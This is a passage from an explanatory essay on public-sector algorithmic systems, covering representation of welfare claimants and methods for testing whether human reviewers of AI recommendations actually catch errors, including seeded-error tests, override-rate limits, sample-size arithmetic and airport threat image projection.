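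De Zwart also questioned the city's aim, asking why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system could have used much of the same data and expertise, but even careful review of flagged applications would not have led the city to it.

### Who counts, and who speaks for them

The people who bear a system's errors have the strongest claim to a say, but they may not agree. False alarms from a child welfare score fall on parents, while missed dangers fall on children, who can't attend meetings. A hiring system affects applicants who never meet and who lose interest in the employer once it rejects them. Taxpayers have a stake in preventing fraud, but a claimant whose rent depends on the result has a larger one.

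Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested whether other people can speak for claimants, using 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would rather have a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI decide welfare claims. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI, by 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness when asked to predict their answers, even in the British study, which paid them for accuracy. Claimants in the British study were roughly correct when they predicted non-claimants' answers.

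The gaps are modest, and the choices were hypothetical. But Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that having once claimed benefits, or knowing someone who does, improved non-claimants' predictions. That is a reason to seat current claimants on a review body rather than rely on officials who once claimed benefits.

Representing welfare recipients is still difficult. Amsterdam's council had at most 15 members for a city with about 35,000 recipients. People who volunteer for such bodies tend to have more time and stronger opinions than their neighbours. Drawing members by lot from the list of claimants would reduce this problem, but people who serve once don't gain the decades of experience that van der Vliet had. A body could draw some members by lot and have claimants' organisations nominate the others.

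### Expertise, pay and capture

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check trial, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the model, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council's objection to using age was specific enough for the developers to act on. Its members knew how an investigation affects a household, which the developers needed to learn from others. They were less equipped to notice a problem de Zwart raised, that a model can be fair to women and to migrants but still unfair to migrant women. A review body needs both kinds of knowledge. The German rule on experts is a good way to supply the second, and the body should choose the expert itself.

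Claimants usually attend meetings unpaid, while city staff attend on salary. Paying claimants is fair and lets a wider range of people take part. However, the fee could reduce their benefits if the benefit office counts it as income, so the office should exempt it in advance.

Paying members creates a risk of capture, in which they come to serve the agency they are supposed to examine. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* describes "rubberstamp" advisory committees whose purpose was to win citizens' support for plans already made. Capture is harder when members have fixed terms, a separate budget and a right to publish their advice, when the agency doesn't choose them, and when their body is protected from abolition. A body that a city can dissolve has reason to be careful about what it says. Amsterdam discontinued its Participation Council in 2024, although nothing suggests that this was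 a punishment for the council's advice on Smart Check.

A community body can also misuse its power, by refusing everything or by protecting its own members at others' expense. It should therefore give written reasons for its decisions, as a manager who vetoes an update should. Approvals should also expire, perhaps after two years, so that a system stays in use only if the body approves it again.

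### When the majority approves

A public vote can go against the people a system affects. Suppose 20 of every 100 residents of a city claim benefits. If 30% of claimants and 70% of other residents vote for a fraud-detection model, it passes with 62% support. A separate vote for claimants would show that most of them oppose it. Giving them a veto would settle the conflict in their favour. That is reasonable if the dispute is, for example, over how many honest people may be investigated, but less reasonable if it is over whether the city may check for fraud at all.

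Some matters should not depend on a vote by either the public or the affected community. A majority can't authorise unlawful discrimination, and a community body can't waive the rights of a member who disagrees. These limits also apply within the affected group, because most claimants might accept a model that investigates mainly migrants.

The Dutch parliament passed the legislation behind SyRI, a secret system that combined personal data from many databases to pick out possible welfare fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) recounts that the government introduced the system despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's own legal adviser. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life. By then the government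 had been combining citizens' data for about six years. Courts can protect an outvoted minority, but they need someone with the money and patience to sue, and they usually act after the system has been used on people.

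## Testing whether oversight works

Courts, councils and claimants' panels usually learn about human review from the organisation that runs it, which gives them a policy, training records and an assurance that a person checks every case. An organisation could supply all of these even if its reviewers caught hardly any errors. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, the organisation or an inspector has to give them some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they correct.

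### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's article on human oversight.

An auditor can turn the article into a checklist that covers whether the reviewer knows about automation bias, whether she has had training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. This is easy to do, and auditors already work this way. But someone could always add another item, such as reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts, and an office could satisfy every item even if nobody there reads the files.

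In an empirical test, reviewers use the system for a set period, and evaluators measure whether the reviewers notice and correct bad outputs. Such tests can also compare designs, such as two versions of a screen. They measure oversight directly, but they require people who know how to run and interpret them. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after every update or change of staff.

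Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But an office with poor oversight can still clearly pass a checklist. It would be safer to use the checklist only to rule offices out. An office whose reviewers have no power to override fails without an experiment, while one that meets every item on the checklist still needs to be tested.

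An office also can't simply look up a catch rate in the research. Most work on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software can log every change. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. If one reviewer changes 20 at random and another changes 20 after reading the files, both have an override rate of 2%.

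| | Changes 20 at random | Reads the files |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 0.4 on average | 12 |
| Catch rate | 2% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations changed | 19.6 on average | 8 |
| False override rate | 2% | 0.8% |
| Wrong decisions left | 39.2 on average | 16 |

Without review, 20 decisions would be wrong. The first reviewer nearly doubles that number and the second cuts it by a fifth, but a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

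The override rate can still expose bad oversight, because reviewers can't catch more errors than they make changes:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. Poland's job centre advisers changed 0.58% of the categories the algorithm assigned. Assuming that 5% of those categories were wrong, the advisers' changes corrected at most 12% of the errors. Some advisers also influenced the category through the answers they entered. When compared with the error rate, a low override rate can show that reviewers miss most errors, but a high one can't show that they catch most of them.

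### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known wrong recommendation placed among real ones. The first step is to choose errors that the system makes or plausibly could make, and successful appeals are a good source of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts seeded with out-of-date figures, transposed digits and another company's numbers. A benefits office could use last year's wages, £2,140 in place of £1,240, or the record of a different claimant with the same name. It should include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals. Two experts should independently agree that each seeded recommendation is wrong and that a competent reviewer could discover the error.

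The office then hides these cases in normal work. They should arrive through the usual queue, at the usual pace, with the letters and case history that a real file would have. Reviewers should know that the office runs tests, but not which cases are tests. Invented claimants are better than real ones, because a test might make real claimants wait longer for their money, but somebody has to answer the phone if a reviewer calls an invented claimant. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), lists a related option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

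Next, the office has to stop each seeded case before it takes effect. Once the reviewer submits a decision, the software should hold the case, using a marker she can't see. The payment and letter systems should separately reject every test identity, in case the first block fails. The office must also keep test cases out of its statistics and training data. Otherwise a model that learns from staff decisions, as DWP's does, would learn from made-up frauds. Afterwards, the office should show the reviewer the error.

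The office also needs to plant *correct* recommendations, including some that look odd at first, to measure the false override rate. The catch rate doesn't measure how often overseers reject sound work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that giving language-model overseers a detailed record of how the work had been done cut the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound work they rejected from 39% to 60%. Among 500 flawed and 500 sound items, they would catch seven more errors and wrongly reject 105 more sound items.

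Recording what the reviewer looked at helps show whether they missed an error because they didn't check the evidence or because they checked it and didn't notice the problem. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the seeded errors when it could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not improve at the same rate, but the same distinction applies to them. A caseworker who never opened the payslip may need more time, while one who opened it and missed the wrong year may need training or a clearer screen.

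### How many seeded errors are enough

A test on a sample gives only an estimate. For a true catch rate *p* and *n* seeded errors, about 95 tests in 100 will land within this margin of the true rate:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If an office actually catches 60% of errors, a test with 50 seeded errors has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Quadrupling the number of seeded errors to 200 halves the margin to about 7 points. Fifty are plenty to distinguish this office from one that catches 5% of errors, but not from one that catches 50%.

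The formula treats each case as an independent trial. If two people handle all 200 cases, the result is much better evidence about those two than about their 30 colleagues. False overrides are rarer, so measuring them requires a separate, large sample. At a true rate of 2%, a test with 200 correct recommendations would produce four false overrides on average, but could produce none or eight.

Reviewing 200 seeded errors at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours of staff time. An office that reviews 90 cases a day, 3% of them seeded errors, would need about 74 working days to review all 200. A large benefits department can manage that, but a small employer might have to share test cases with others or get them from its provider.

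### The precedent in airport security

Airports have run seeded-error tests for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the security screener flags the bag as suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it inserted a fake image. If it did, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags.

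Until recently, it was unclear whether TIP scores predict how well screeners find real weapons. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above another's had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85% of items.

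Screeners scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, though, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The flaw that made threats easier to spot was an item lying at an odd angle to everything around it, but they estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

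TIP may also make screeners more alert. People often miss things that rarely appear, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when a target appears in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. Adding extra Ts, each followed by feedback, helped them find the rare real ones without raising false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the extra Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and not through the feedback alone. But when there were two targets, students mainly got better at finding the one that was added more often. A benefits office that seeds only wrong income figures may therefore train its staff to look at income and neglect everything else.

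Airport security tests in the United States show why managers shouldn't test their own staff. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local officials run covert tests at airports, then hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 of them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The earlier pass rates were probably too high, partly because screeners recognised the people carrying the test weapons. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognise.

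Baggage screening is a precedent for the method, but its numbers don't apply to casework. A screener looks for an object that is either in the picture or not, while a caseworker may have to phone an employer before she can tell that anything is wrong.

### Two standards of success

A catch rate measures how many errors reviewers catch, but not whether having people and the system work together is worthwhile. After their heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues proposed that oversight may count as successful if people and the system together either do better than the system alone or do no worse than people without it. The same team can meet one standard and fail the other, as these invented accuracy figures show.

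| | System alone | People alone | Together | Beats the system? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System working well | 90% | 75% | 85% | No | Yes |
| System with a fault | 60% | 75% | 70% | Yes | No |

Any result between the two solo scores passes one standard and fails the other, so an organisation that picks its standard after seeing the results can almost always report a success.

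The right standard depends on what an office is deciding. An office that already uses a system and is deciding whether to pay for reviewers should test whether they improve on the system's decisions. If it has caseworkers and is deciding whether to buy a system, it should test whether the system makes their decisions worse. To justify having both, an office should have to meet both standards or show some other benefit, such as a hearing for the claimant. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who prevents ten mistaken evictions but adds 20 trivial errors would appear to make decisions worse.

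To apply either standard, the office needs all three scores on comparable cases, so some staff have to decide without seeing the recommendation. Gaube and colleagues describe a more basic form of success, *handover*, in which people take over safely when the system fails. A catch rate does not measure handover. The office could test it by switching the system off for a day, with notice and extra staff, and checking whether caseworkers can still decide claims correctly.

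### Checks on ordinary cases

Seeded tests can only show whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant. In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a random sample of real cases from the source records, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person investigates why. This can uncover unexpected kinds of error, but not errors that both reviewers make or facts missing from the records.

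An audit of agreements examines cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, because those include every error she missed. The auditor checks whether the reviewer opened the important documents and gave a reason specific to the case. This works well for finding rubber-stamping, but it gives a poor estimate of the catch rate because few agreements contain errors. The careful reviewer in the table above left eight errors among 980 agreements, and the random one left about 20. A sample of 100 agreements would contain, on average, about one error for the careful reviewer and two for the random one, far too few to tell them apart.

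Review times can show that oversight failed, but not that it worked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should itself be longer than a competent reviewer needs. The 1.2-second average reported at Cigna is enough to show that nobody read the files, but an average of 12 minutes would show only that the files were open for that long.

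Successful appeals reveal errors that reviewers let through. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a low number of appeals may mean only that people don't know how to appeal or fear the consequences. The paper suggests also tracking whether people can actually use the process, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same error recurs. In Robodebt, recurrence would have been the most informative measure, because the tribunal kept setting aside debts that were based on the same averaging.

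### Where testing becomes difficult

Reviewers can learn to recognise the seeded errors used to test them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on planted images rose over four years. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. An office should retire seeded errors that almost everyone catches and keep adding new ones. It should also check whether reviewers do equally well on types of error they have never met in a test.

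Rare errors are even harder to test for. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the office makes 3% of its cases planted errors, reviewers will see 30 planted errors for every real one. This may make them more alert than they would otherwise be, so the measured catch rate could fall if the tests stopped. Planting fewer errors is more realistic but takes longer to give a usable result. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) planted 127 errors at a higher density than in real reports and describes its results as "stress-tested detection capability". That description seems right for any test with an unusually high share of errors.

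Some decisions depend on what is fair, and Langer and colleagues point out that there is no agreed right answer to test these against. An office can still plant errors in the case files, such as a missing letter from the claimant or a rule that no longer applies, and check whether reviewers notice. It can also give the same case to several reviewers and see how much they differ, or send out two versions that differ only in the claimant's name. These comparisons measure consistency and bias, but reviewers who are consistently too harsh could still pass them.

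Testing reviewers is also a form of staff surveillance, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores. Apart from the privacy concern, individual scores are unreliable unless they are based on many test items. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for individuals. At that level, at least 80% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences between them. Reaching it took an average of 214 planted images per screener. A caseworker who reviews 30 files a day, 3% of them seeded errors, would take about a working year to see that many. The number would differ in a benefits office, but a manager who reprimands someone for missing three seeded errors out of five is mostly punishing bad luck. The office should use the results to judge the oversight arrangement and give individuals their own results privately.

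### After a failed test

The office should set its pass mark, the sample size and the margin it will tolerate before the test, as the ICO recommends for test plans generally. A sensible minimum is the break-even point, where reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers wrongly change 0.8% of the correct ones, they have to catch more than about 40% of the errors for review to reduce the total number of errors. The mark should be much higher where mistakes are severe.

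If reviewers fail the test, the office should first limit the harm to people still receiving decisions that depend on them, for example by holding all refusals for a full second review or returning to manual decisions while it finds the cause. The ICO suggests having such a fallback ready. The office should also look for past errors, starting with the types that reviewers missed in the test. If reviewers caught 10% of seeded errors and have handled 10,000 recommendations since they last passed, of which 2% were wrong, about 180 errors probably got through.

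Airports often require retraining for screeners who score too low. Training that includes cases known to be wrong, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, may help people who looked at the evidence and misread it. It will do little for people who have 90 seconds per file or whose manager dislikes overrides. The test result alone may not show which problem an office has. According to GAO's follow-up report, TSA concluded in 2017 that TIP kept screeners vigilant but did not provide the information needed to design training, because it inserted threats at random.

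Somebody also has to check that the repairs happen. GAO found that TSA made national recommendations after its covert tests but did not track whether airports carried them out. TSA later fixed this. A deployer should give each repair an owner and a deadline, report the failure to the regulator or community body that relies on the review, and test again with new seeded errors. If reviewers fail a second time, the deployer should stop presenting them as a safeguard. It can then have people decide without the system or, where the law allows, admit that the decisions are automated and give those affected the notices and appeal rights that apply to automated decisions.
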